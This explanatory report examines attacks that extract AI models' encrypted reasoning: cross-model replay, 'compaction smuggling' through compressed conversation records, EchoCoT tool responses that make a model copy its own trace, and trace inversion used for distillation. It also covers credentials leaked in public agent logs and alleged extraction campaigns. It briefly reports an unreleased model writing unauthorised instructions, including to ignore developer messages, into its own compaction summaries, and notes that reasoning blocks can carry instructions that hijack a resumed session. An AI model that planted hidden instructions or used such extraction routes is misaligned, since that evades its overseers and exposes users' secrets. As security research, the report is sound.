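Researchers could test the procedure on an open-weight model family, whose reasoning anyone can read. They would take a trace from a large model, put it where a smaller model from the same family expects its own reasoning, and ask for a transcript. They could skip the encryption, which plays no part in the copying. They could then measure the word error rate, a standard measure in speech recognition:

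WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the transcript replaces, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number of words in the original. With tokens in place of words, the last transcript in the table above would have an error rate of 15%, although its length error is zero.

Neither Panfilov and colleagues nor Javaheri and colleagues report such a test. The closest comparison is in *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which used a different method to obtain reasoning from models. Luo and colleagues first tried the method on two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, and compared the extracted text with the models' normal reasoning. The two shared much of their vocabulary and rough structure, and the models solved nearly as many problems as they did with normal reasoning. But the models produced the extracted text by reasoning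 afresh with their normal reasoning switched off, so there was no original to transcribe. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how accurately a decoder model copies.

Showing that the transcripts are useful for training another model would not prove that they are the real reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues had a small model expand summaries into full traces, which were similarly useful even though nobody expected them to match the originals.

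An open-weight test would show how well that model family copies, but Haiku 4.5 or Luna might do better or worse. Outsiders also largely can't test those models directly anymore. By August 2026, after the providers had responded to their report, Panfilov and colleagues could no longer reproduce their main results. Javaheri and colleagues still gained access through Microsoft's cloud.

Each provider holds its own decryption keys, so it could settle the question for the original transcripts by decrypting a sample of the blocks and comparing the traces with what the researchers recovered. OpenAI has confirmed that the reported attack paths were real, but that does not establish how accurate the transcripts are.

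## What did published agent logs leak, and whom else can replay harm?

People can decode their own reasoning blocks to see how a model handled their questions, but they may find someone else's passwords if they decode the blocks in that person's published log.

AI agents carry out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or browsing websites. Their session logs record the user's requests, every tool call with its result, the model's answers and the reasoning blocks. Some developers publish these logs so that others can check a benchmark result or resume a long run. Others commit them to a public code repository with the rest of a project, perhaps without noticing.

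### Why publishers could not clean their logs

A careful developer searches a log for passwords and personal details and deletes any they find before publishing it. But neither the developer nor a program that scans for secrets can read a reasoning block, so the developer can either remove the block or publish it without knowing what it contains.

The visible answers don't reliably show what the hidden reasoning contains. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), by Tommaso Green and colleagues, had already studied models whose reasoning anyone can read. According to Panfilov and colleagues, it showed that the reasoning regularly repeats private details that don't appear in the answer.

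A model may even write down a secret in the course of deciding not to reveal it. In one trace that Panfilov and colleagues decoded, Claude Haiku 4.5 notes that the user has pasted an API key into the chat, copies out the key, and then decides not to repeat it in the answer. Even if the model keeps to that plan, the key is still in the block next to the answer.

The researchers repeatedly found that a request to clean up a log can have the same effect. When a user asks the agent to anonymise the session, the model goes back through the conversation in its hidden reasoning and lists the values to remove. In one example, GPT-5.2 Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, lists the API keys to remove from a repository before it goes on GitHub. Even if the agent then deletes every key from the readable text, the list remains in a new block of hidden reasoning at the end of the log. The researchers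 do not report how many of the leaks arose this way.

Web-browsing agents show similar behaviour in *readable* notes. *AgentTell* (2026) tested whether such agents reveal private information through the options they choose on a website. In 840 sessions, the agent chose a neutral option but had already named the secret in its notes. In all but one of these sessions, the agent cited the instruction to protect the user's privacy in its reasoning.

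### What the scan found

Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face that still contained reasoning blocks. They decoded 315,320 blocks, about 47 per session. They found that 1,028 blocks (0.3%) and 328 sessions (4.9%) contained at least one genuine leak. Affected sessions had about three leaking blocks on average.

The sessions reportedly came from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, but all the decoded blocks came from GPT (237,209) or Claude (78,111), so the results don't cover Gemini.

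The paper gives several totals because the researchers counted at different stages. All the figures below are for distinct items, so a password that appears in ten blocks counts once.

| Type of item | All sources | Genuine user sessions | Genuine sessions, only in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
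| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The 367 personal items and 182 credentials in the paper's abstract come from the first column, which includes benchmark runs. Much of that personal information belongs to fictional people, such as the invented user in the ClawBench browser tasks. All nine payment cards came from benchmarks. The paper's figure of 912 items is the first column's total without the "other" row.

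The 704 items from genuine sessions are a better measure of harm to real people, though excluding the benchmarks may miss a few real leaks, since the people who ran them could have exposed their own keys.

The most urgent of the 704 items are the credentials: 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens (which let a program use an account without a password) and 7 private keys (which can give access to a server). The personal information includes 130 names, 36 postal addresses and 30 personal email addresses. File and repository paths are the largest category, with 279 items. They may reveal a username or the name of a project, but they rarely give anyone access to anything.

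Some of the people named in the logs may never have used an AI agent. In one decoded trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recalculates commissions for what appears to be a hair salon and lists people by name, with the treatment and price for each.

An attacker could read 640 of the 704 items without decoding anything, because the same values also appear in the readable part of the log. Only 16 credentials appear in the reasoning alone: 11 API keys, 3 access tokens and 2 passwords. Panfilov and colleagues reply that this proportion is not the main concern, because all 62 API keys would still be in the blocks even if every user had cleaned the readable text. This is a good reason to remove the blocks in future, but 16 credentials is the fairer measure of what decoding added to the leaks in these logs.

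That is a small number compared with ordinary leaks. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that counted 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025. Cybernews reports in *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 readable secrets in public settings files from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Apiiro also found that common scanning programs miss many passwords in commands because they look for typical key formats. Someone reading the file can still spot such a password, but couldn't spot one inside an encrypted block.

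### How reliable the labels are

Two language-model classifiers sorted the decoded text. The first, Haiku 4.5, was set up to miss as little as possible and flagged 27,165 blocks (8.6%), which contained 76,778 suspicious items. Many were harmless, such as placeholder keys or the names of settings without their values. The second kept 2,194 items as genuine, before the researchers removed duplicates. Of 966 supposed API keys, it kept 90.

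The second classifier's instructions told it to label an item as genuine when in doubt, and to ignore any indication that a key had been revoked or was only for testing. This made high counts more likely, and the count includes credentials that look real but may no longer work. It would have been improper for the researchers to test them, because that would have meant using strangers' accounts.

The classifier sometimes received several values together, and the whole group counted if one value was genuine. This may explain why file paths are the largest category among the items it accepted, even though it was instructed to reject them.

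Panfilov and colleagues do not report checking a sample of the labels by hand, so the error rate is unknown. Even a low rate could matter, because most of the flagged material was harmless. The second classifier found leaks in 1,028 of the 6,950 blocks it judged. Suppose, hypothetically, that only 700 blocks contained a real leak and the classifier recognised all of them. If it also wrongly accepted 5% of the other 6,250, it would report about 1,012 leaking blocks, and almost a third of them would be false alarms.

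The scan may also have missed many leaks. The first classifier flagged 27,165 blocks, but the second judged only 6,950 of them. The researchers do not explain what happened to the rest, which may have gone unchecked. It is therefore unclear whether 0.3% is too high or too low.

### Why the rates may not apply to other logs

The sessions are not a random sample of agent use or of published logs, and the researchers call their search non-exhaustive. Three quarters of the decoded blocks came from GPT models, and the rates of 0.3% and 4.9% include benchmark runs. The sample also leaves out publishers who had removed their blocks and may have been more careful in other ways.

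Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more secrets than published ones, because agents inside a company are more likely to handle sensitive data. They did not test this, but it is plausible because people choose which sessions to publish, and many would leave out one that involved a customer database.

*Soei* (2026) searched the readable records of 45 agent sessions in one developer's private logs and also found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of them (36%). The agents had often repeated these strings. Their messages contained 654 matching records and the commands they issued contained 628, compared with only 44 in the developer's own prompts. The 36% rate comes from only one person and is not directly comparable with the 4.9% for public sessions, because *Soei* searched readable text for patterns and did not decode any reasoning.

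Private logs can also be stolen. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had shared old session logs with its supplier Fireworks AI. In 2026, an attacker copied them using an access key that Fireworks had exposed. Some of the logs contained readable credentials, which gave the attacker access to several of Cursor's internal tools, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. The attacker later used another stolen credential to distribute a tampered programming extension, which up to 5,000 users may have received.

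TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that the exposed credentials affected less than 0.01% of Cursor's customers. Even a very low leak rate can therefore be enough for a serious break-in. Neither report mentions encrypted reasoning, but if stolen logs contain portable blocks of it, an attacker could search those too, even in logs whose readable text the company had cleaned.

### Hazardous content and hidden instructions

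Replay can also harm people whose data appears in no log. A model's reasoning can contain hazardous information that its visible answer withholds, so decoding the reasoning may give an attacker material that the model's safeguards were meant to withhold. A reasoning block can also carry instructions that a later session treats as the model's own earlier thinking, so a developer who resumes a stranger's published session may unknowingly run an agent that works against them. Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated both attacks in their own tests but do not report finding either in the public logs.

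### How the researchers handled the secrets

To measure the leaks, the researchers had to decode strangers' private data. They report that they worked in an isolated environment and deleted the recovered secrets as soon as the automated classification and counting finished. Before publishing, they informed the model providers, Microsoft and Hugging Face. They also shared their preliminary findings so that the providers and dataset platforms could protect the people affected. They do not mention contacting the publishers of the logs directly.

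Deleting the secrets protected the people in the logs, but it also prevents anyone from checking the labels. The deletion was also incomplete, because the paper reprints some decoded passages with the sensitive values only partly masked.

Because Haiku 4.5 was the first classifier, the reasoning decoded from OpenAI users' sessions had to pass through the systems of Anthropic or one of its resellers before the researchers could count the leaks. This raises another privacy question, which the paper does not discuss.

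### What publishers should do

Panfilov and colleagues advise anyone who publishes agent logs to remove all reasoning blocks first if the agent had access to secrets or private information. They also advise against keeping raw logs that contain these blocks in shared workspaces or repositories, even after cleaning the readable text. Readers of a published log lose little, since they could not read the blocks anyway. The main drawback is that a model resuming the session would have to continue without its earlier reasoning.

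Deleting the blocks from logs that are already public is not enough, because someone may have downloaded the logs, and a code repository normally keeps old versions of its files. Developers also copy, or fork, one another's repositories. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and Liu (2026) studied add-on packages for agents and found that attempts to clean up leaked secrets failed because of forking. They judged 89.6% of the leaked credentials to be immediately exploitable.

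The publisher should therefore replace the credentials, so that the old ones stop working wherever copies remain. In their summary of the research, Panfilov and colleagues advise treating a shared log with blocks as a possible disclosure of everything the model reasoned about. The publisher cannot check the blocks, and searching the readable log would not find every credential the agent could have seen. It is therefore safest to replace them all, including any in files the agent opened or in notes it kept from earlier sessions.

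Exposed credentials still need to be replaced despite the providers' fixes. The fixes make the blocks harder to decode from now on, and providers could go further by retiring the old encryption keys. But neither step helps if someone decoded a log before the fixes, and the scan could not show whether anyone had. Replacing credentials does not protect the names and home addresses in the logs. For those, a publisher can only remove the blocks, ask the hosting site to take down known copies and tell the people affected.

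## What is extracted reasoning worth to a rival developer, and has anyone taken it?

A published agent log may interest a rival developer even if it contains nothing private, because its reasoning blocks hold worked examples of how a leading model solves problems. The person who ran the agent has already paid for that reasoning, so the rival would only have to decode it. The rival's gain depends on how much the trace adds to the answers and summaries that every customer can read.

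### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

In distillation, a developer usually trains the student model to predict the teacher model's text one token at a time. For a question q and a text made up of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, training reduces the loss

L = − Σ log p(wᵢ | q, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote next. The sum runs over every token in the text, so a long trace corrects the student at thousands of points in the work. An answer corrects it only at the end.

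When Opus 4.8 factorised 8,139,881, its visible answer gave only the result, which teaches a student model a fact about one number. The trace also included trying and rejecting small primes, a procedure the student can use on other numbers. Many other visible answers include a tidy derivation, but they usually leave out the failed attempts.

Traces also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the attempts that reach the right answer more likely. If no attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from the problem. Suppose a student model solves a hard problem 0.1% of the time. Eight attempts then have a 0.8% chance of including a success. If distillation first raises the student's rate to 5%, that chance rises to 34%. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, calls this a flywheel because a model that can initially solve more problems learns from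 more advanced examples, and each cycle builds on the last.

### What a rival can reconstruct without the trace

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested how far a rival could get with only the visible text. Their method, trace inversion, has three stages:

1. The attacker takes a model whose reasoning is readable, called the surrogate, and collects its traces for 10,000 questions. Another model condenses each trace into a summary. The attacker then trains an inversion model to turn a question, summary and answer back into a full trace.
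2. The attacker puts 10,000 other questions to the source model. The inversion model writes a plausible trace for each one from the summary and answer that the source model returns.
3. The attacker trains the student on these reconstructed traces, each followed by the source model's answer.

The researchers used two source models: GPT-5.4 mini, whose reasoning is hidden, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model whose reasoning is visible. This let them compare R1's genuine traces with reconstructed ones. They used R1 and a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as surrogates. The table shows the percentage of problems that one student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved. MATH500 consists of competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and mathematics.

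| What the student trained on | GPT-5.4 mini as source: MATH500 | GPT-5.4 mini as source: JEEBench | R1 as source: MATH500 | R1 as source: JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2 | 28.3 | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| Answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 61.0 | 21.6 |
| Summaries and answers | 19.8 | 1.6 | 63.0 | 24.0 |
| Reconstructed traces, weak surrogate | 73.2 | 31.6 | 71.8 | 36.3 |
| Reconstructed traces, R1 as surrogate | 76.0 | 43.7 | 74.4 | 37.1 |
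| Genuine traces | Not available | Not available | 72.2 | 43.7 |

The student scored 71.2% on MATH500 before any of this training. Training on answers alone lowered its score to 68.4%, while training on reconstructed traces from GPT-5.4 mini raised it to 76.0%. That is 4.8 points above the original student and 7.6 points above the student trained on answers.

Some of that gain may also have come from R1 rather than from OpenAI's model. A student trained on R1's own traces scored 72.2% on MATH500 and 43.7% on JEEBench, so the reconstructions added nothing on JEEBench. A second student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 59.6% on MATH500 when trained on R1's own traces and 52.4% when trained on the reconstructions. Zhang and colleagues point out that R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, and they expect inversion to help most when the source model is much stronger than any model the attacker already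 has.

The results with the weak surrogate are better evidence that a student can learn from hidden reasoning it never sees. Training Qwen directly on the weak surrogate's traces lowered its MATH500 score to 63.2%. Using the surrogate only to train the inversion model raised the score to 73.2%. Qwen could learn little from the surrogate, so most of the difference probably came from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries.

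Training on summaries alone harmed the student model. In one published example, GPT-5.4 mini's summary lists the steps of a vector problem without carrying any of them out. A student model that imitates such text may learn to do the same.

The comparison with R1 indicates how much genuine traces add. The Qwen student scored 0.4 points higher on MATH500 and 7.4 points higher on JEEBench with genuine traces than with the weak surrogate's reconstructions. The Llama student scored 9.4 points higher on MATH500 but 0.4 points lower on JEEBench. When R1 itself served as the surrogate, the reconstructions sometimes beat the genuine traces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that raw reasoning contains dead ends, which a reconstruction written with the answer in view leaves out.

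Decoding the genuine trace therefore added between zero and about nine points in these tests, depending on the student and the subject. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the paper reports both 76.0% and 77.6% for what appears to be the same experiment. Using 15,000 questions instead of 10,000 also closed some of the gap, bringing the Qwen student to 80.8% on MATH500.

### What is left after reinforcement learning

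Javaheri and colleagues argue that a serious rival would probably follow distillation with reinforcement learning, and they tested whether genuine traces keep their advantage afterwards.

Their main student was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta. In the first experiment, the teacher was an open Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, so the researchers had its full traces. One model summarised each trace, and a second, weak model, the expander, turned the summary back into a full solution. The researchers trained one copy of the student on the full traces and another on the expanded summaries, using the same roughly 8,000 mathematics questions. These two copies and a third that had skipped distillation then went through the same reinforcement learning. GSM8K is the easiest of the three benchmarks.

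| Distilled on | Average before reinforcement learning | GSM8K after | Minerva Math after | MATH500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2% | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces | 19.8% | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Expanded summaries | 14.9% | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |

Training on full traces gave the student a clear lead before reinforcement learning, but afterwards that lead disappeared on the two harder benchmarks. Training on expanded summaries gave a slightly higher score on MATH500, but with 500 problems the standard error at these scores is about 1.8 points, so the two results are indistinguishable.

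On GSM8K, however, the student trained on expanded summaries scored 12 points lower than the one trained on full traces, and also lower than the one that skipped distillation. Javaheri and colleagues focus on the harder benchmarks because a rival would mainly want help with hard problems. A second round of distillation and reinforcement learning, on harder questions, closed the gap on GSM8K, but the student trained on full traces then led by 2.6 points on Minerva Math and 1.8 on MATH500. The researchers acknowledge this small gap, and it is unclear whether more training would widen it.

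The study has no student trained on answers alone, so it does not show what a trace adds to an answer after reinforcement learning. It does show that students gained no lasting benefit from training on unexpanded summaries or on solutions the expander wrote without a summary. The benefit therefore depended on both the content of the summaries and its expansion into worked steps.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They had full traces only for the first two, whose reasoning they had decoded with the replay attack. After reinforcement learning, students trained on expanded summaries again performed about as well as those trained on full traces. If that held for larger models, a rival would gain little by decoding the blocks, because the summaries already provide most of what it needs.

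There is reason to doubt that it would hold. After training on Claude's full traces and then reinforcement learning, the student averaged 29.1% across the three benchmarks. It averaged 28.8% with GPT-5 mini's traces and 30.5% with traces from the Qwen teacher, a freely available model with 14 billion parameters. Since the student learned no more from Claude than from Qwen, it may be too small to benefit from whatever is special about Claude's reasoning. If so, the experiment can't show whether summaries lose it.

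The benefit of distillation also depends on the student. Distillation before reinforcement learning raised the Llama student's average by about six points over reinforcement learning alone, but it raised the averages of three small Qwen students by only 0.5 to 1.3 points. Javaheri and colleagues also compared full traces with expanded summaries using Qwen students, and found that the results with either were no different from those without distillation.

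This affects the study's best-known claim, that reinforcement learning undoes defences against distillation. The researchers tested antidistillation sampling, which alters the teacher's choice of words so that its traces train students badly. A small Qwen student averaged 38.0% after training on unaltered traces and 30.7% after training on moderately altered ones. After reinforcement learning, the two averaged 40.6% and 41.3%, so the damage had disappeared. But a student with no distillation reached 40.3%, so the traces had little value to protect. With a Llama student, for which distillation did help, the damage remained, with averages of 21.4% with altered traces and 27.9% without. The researchers report both results and suggest that the Llama student may simply have had a worse teacher, since the alterations also lower the teacher's own accuracy.

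### What decoding costs

Panfilov and colleagues estimate that it would cost about $720 to decode 10,000 traces with Claude Haiku 4.5, assuming 12,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output for each trace. That makes 120 million tokens in each direction, at a combined price of $6 for a million in and a million out:

120 × $6 = $720

The estimate excludes the cost of generating the reasoning with the source model, which an attacker can avoid only by collecting blocks from public logs. It also assumes that each trace takes one attempt. Fifty attempts per trace, the most the researchers made for GPT models, would cost $36,000 at Haiku's prices, which is still a small sum for a company that trains large models.

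Trace inversion is also cheap. Zhang and colleagues paid $173.28 for GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries for 10,000 questions, though an attacker using their method also has to train an inversion model. A rival's main obstacle is therefore sending many requests without the provider noticing and closing its accounts, rather than the price.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI's September 2026 post about the campaign to extract its models' reasoning is the fullest public account of such an attempt. According to Tom's Hardware, the campaign began at a low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern. OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July. It says people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, were at the core of the campaign, but it is not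 sure that all the operators belonged to one group.

The operators did not learn the method from Panfilov and colleagues' paper, which is dated 10 August, although Green had publicly described his replays in May. During the peak they sent only about four requests per account, so any single account would have been hard to tell from an ordinary customer's.

OpenAI wrote that the attempts were "not necessarily successful". It did not disclose a success rate, which models the operators targeted or how many users had links to Moonshot. Even if every request at the peak had produced a complete trace, the dataset would have been small. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 questions in a university experiment, taken from OpenThoughts, a public collection of 114,000 examples.

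Anthropic goes further and says that extraction succeeded. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot also saved Claude's reasoning blocks and, in new sessions, got Claude to turn them back into full traces, a method Anthropic calls "cross-session replay attacks". Tom's Hardware doesn't mention whether Moonshot chose a weaker Claude model for this task.

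Most of the numbers in Anthropic's accusations concern ordinary use of its models rather than decoded reasoning. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the September report, attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The peak works out to over 800 exchanges per account per day, which suggests automated use but doesn't show how many of the exchanges, if any, involved a replay.

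Only the providers can see this traffic, so outsiders can't check the counts or the names. Both companies compete with the developers they accuse, and accusations of theft support their case for hiding reasoning. But OpenAI weakens its own story by admitting in its post that the attempts may not have succeeded and that several unrelated actors may have been involved. Independent researchers had also shown that the method both companies describe works. It is therefore credible that someone tried to extract reasoning on a large scale. The claim that Moonshot obtained a useful amount of it depends on Anthropic's word.

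Javaheri and colleagues also cite a September advisory in which the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused China-based AI companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". The US government, too, has a stake in the contest with China, so its support for the accusation is not independent.

### The dispute over distillation

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was then "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware. Moonshot's denial came before the two companies' September reports and concerned only the origin of Kimi K3, so it does not answer the allegation that Moonshot replayed reasoning blocks. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's accusation, according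 to Internazionale.

Such disputes can remain unsettled for a long time. In an earlier case, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had copied one of its models to build R1. Javaheri and colleagues say the allegations against DeepSeek, which date from early 2025, were later rebutted and then raised again in 2026.

The companies also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate training method that AI companies apply to their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. It objects to rivals that use fake accounts and break its terms of service and regional restrictions. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended distillation in August as "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works", according to The Indian Express, and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. Meta has an interest in the debate because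 it has published open-weight models that other developers build on.

These positions are closer than they seem. A developer could accept training on answers that a customer has paid for and can read, and still object to anyone decoding reasoning that the provider encrypts. But the experiments with reconstructed traces make that distinction hard to defend in practice. If a rival can get much of the benefit from readable answers and summaries, a ban on decoding would protect the provider less than it appears to.

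### Does Kimi K3 show signs of Claude's reasoning?

A model trained on traces followed by answers learns which kinds of answers follow which kinds of traces. If Kimi K3 had trained on Claude's traces, starting its reasoning with a few words in Claude's style might lead it to answer like Claude. Panfilov and colleagues ran this kind of test after decoding traces from Opus 4.8.

They used 30 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half of them in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). For each question, they placed the first 1% of Opus's decoded trace at the start of Kimi K3's reasoning. In one geometry problem, this prefix was "This is a known". Kimi K3 then wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer.

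The researchers measured how many single tokens, pairs and triples the answer shared with the first 100 tokens of Opus's answer. They drew batches of 1, 10, 50 and 100 attempts, took the closest answer from each batch and averaged the four scores. For comparison, they did the same with Inkling, an open-weight model from the US company Thinking Machines. They also gave Kimi K3 and Inkling prefixes from each other. In each case, they measured overlap with the answer of the model that supplied the prefix.

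| Model tested | Prefix from | Questions | Overlap without prefix | Overlap with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | STEM | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | STEM | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.239 | 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | STEM | 0.337 | 0.359 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | Other | 0.263 | 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | STEM | 0.411 | 0.414 |
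| Inkling | Kimi K3 | Other | 0.306 | 0.320 |

With the Opus prefix, Kimi K3's answers moved closer to Opus's on 29 of the 30 questions, while Inkling's hardly moved. After correction for eight comparisons, only the two increases for Kimi K3 with an Opus prefix remained statistically significant. The last four rows show that a prefix from another model does not always have this effect.

Some individual answers match closely. On a physics question about photons in a ring of cavities, Opus and the prefixed Kimi K3 both begin with the heading "Setting Up the Problem" and continue with almost the same sentence. Kimi K3 begins differently without the prefix.

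Two other measurements support this. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, were much better at predicting the decoded text of Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol than Inkling or DeepSeek-V4-Flash were. An Opus prefix also made the reasoning of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 more like Opus's, and a Sol prefix made Kimi K3's more like Sol's. Inkling and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no comparable change.

The prefix may still have worked by changing Kimi K3's general style. Without it, Kimi K3's answers were less similar to Opus's than Inkling's were. The researchers ran Kimi K3 at low reasoning effort, and in the published examples its own reasoning is in clipped notes. A prefix in full sentences may have switched it to a fuller style, which would look more like Opus's whichever model had written the prefix. None of the eight comparisons tests this by giving Kimi K3 a prefix in similar prose from an unrelated model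 and scoring its answers against Opus's. A change of style would explain the general increase in similarity more easily than it would explain the near-identical sentences, but the scoring also favours close matches because it picks the best of up to 100 attempts.

Even if Kimi K3 learned from Claude, it need not have learned from decoded reasoning. Its training data could have included Claude's readable answers, conversations users had posted online, or reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic's API returned in full. Moonshot could also have reconstructed traces from summaries. The July campaign against OpenAI is an unlikely source because it peaked late in the month, and Moonshot was already denying in July that it had distilled Kimi K3.

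Panfilov and colleagues call their findings suggestive but inconclusive, and state that their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". They began the analysis after the providers had fixed the vulnerability, so they had only a small set of traces, mostly from benchmark questions. The traces were imperfect transcripts, and the researchers did not control how hosting companies ran the open-weight models.

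No one has publicly shown that a developer built a frontier model with decoded reasoning. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Javaheri and colleagues, the largest student model trained on a commercial model's reasoning, genuine or reconstructed, had 8 billion parameters.

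## Can the same reasoning be reached by other routes through the API?

In August 2026, the providers stopped the replays that Panfilov and colleagues had reported. The same month, the security company Xint found that it could still get reasoning out of OpenAI's models through compaction, the feature that compresses long conversations. Other researchers have extracted reasoning without using a second model to read it.

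### Reasoning inside a compaction record

Developers can compact a conversation in their own programs, but OpenAI also offers compaction as an API feature. A model compresses the conversation, and the server returns the result encrypted. The developer then sends this compaction record with the next request in place of the older messages.

Xint published its attack, which it calls "compaction smuggling", on 26 October. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Xint generated reasoning with GPT-5.6 Sol, had it compacted, and passed the record to the older models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which wrote out the reasoning. The attack worked at every level of reasoning effort that Xint tested.

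It has two steps:

M = S (H, P)

Y = W (M, R)

S is the source model, P is its reasoning trace, and H is the rest of the conversation. M is the text of the compaction record, which the server encrypts for the customer and later decrypts for the decoder model, W. R is the attacker's request, and Y is the readable output.

OpenAI's August fixes stopped customers from replaying reasoning to other models, but they did not cover compaction records. Xint's attack ran compaction on Sol, which is allowed to process its own reasoning, and gave GPT-4o only the resulting record, which held the contents of the reasoning block.

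The record also bypassed the older restriction that kept earlier OpenAI models from processing GPT-5.6 blocks, so Xint could use GPT-4o, which OpenAI never trained to reason before answering.

Infosecurity Magazine does not mention whether anyone checked the recovered text for accuracy. The reasoning passes through two models, and either can introduce errors. If each model preserved 95% of the tokens, for example, about 90% would survive both steps. Compaction is meant to shorten a conversation, so Sol may also have condensed some of the reasoning before GPT-4o received it. Comparing the output's length with the billed token count would reveal heavy condensing.

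OpenAI confirmed the flaw, paid Xint a $6,000 bounty and deployed a fix on 23 October. It has not publicly described the fix. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI had already confirmed in a 30 September post that outside researchers had found vulnerabilities in conversation compaction. If Xint's flaw was one of them, OpenAI acknowledged the problem about three weeks before fixing it.

An earlier leak had suggested that encryption would not protect these records. gu-log's *Reverse-Engineering Codex* (2026), a blog article that retells a post on X, describes how someone extracted hidden instructions in March from the compaction feature of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The instructions were almost the same as those in an open-source version, so the leak did little harm.

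OpenAI has a strong reason to keep compaction. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) refers to compaction and keeping earlier reasoning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a puzzle game in which no frontier model on the benchmark's leaderboard had got past the first level.

Compaction records can also carry unwanted instructions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, during training, an unreleased OpenAI model occasionally wrote unauthorised instructions into its own compaction summaries. One instruction was to ignore messages from the developer. Customers cannot check an encrypted record for such instructions.

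### Getting a model to copy its own reasoning

A reasoning model keeps its reasoning trace in its input while it waits for a tool to respond. *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this to make models write out their own reasoning. The attacker supplies the tool, so they can read whatever the model sends to it and choose its responses. Over several exchanges, these responses lead the model to include more of its trace in what it sends.

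The researchers had another language model develop these responses in advance. It judged its progress by the reported number of reasoning tokens and, where available, the provider's summary. The researchers then used the same series of responses for every question they asked a given model.

The researchers first attacked three models whose reasoning they could read: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-Plus and GLM-5.2. The attack did not use the original traces, but the researchers checked the results against them afterwards. They counted an extraction as successful if its length was within 10% of the original's and at least 90% of the original tokens appeared in exactly matching passages. A stricter test required a length within 1% and a match of at least 99%.

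The table shows the percentage of successful extractions. OpenThoughts supplied 360 questions from several subjects, and the other three sets supplied 100 each. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

| Target model | OpenThoughts | OpenThoughts, stricter test | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4 | 46.1 | 80 | 71 | 64 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30.8 | 22.8 | 19 | 12 | 37 |
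| GLM-5.2 | 41.9 | 31.1 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

The paper's headline rate of 80% is therefore the best result for one model on one set of mathematics problems. Some of the copies are still nearly exact. DeepSeek's copy of a 21,106-token trace was 21,109 tokens long, and only three of the 1,132 lines differed, all in how they wrote mathematical symbols. But DeepSeek's success rate fell to 32% for traces of more than 16,000 tokens.

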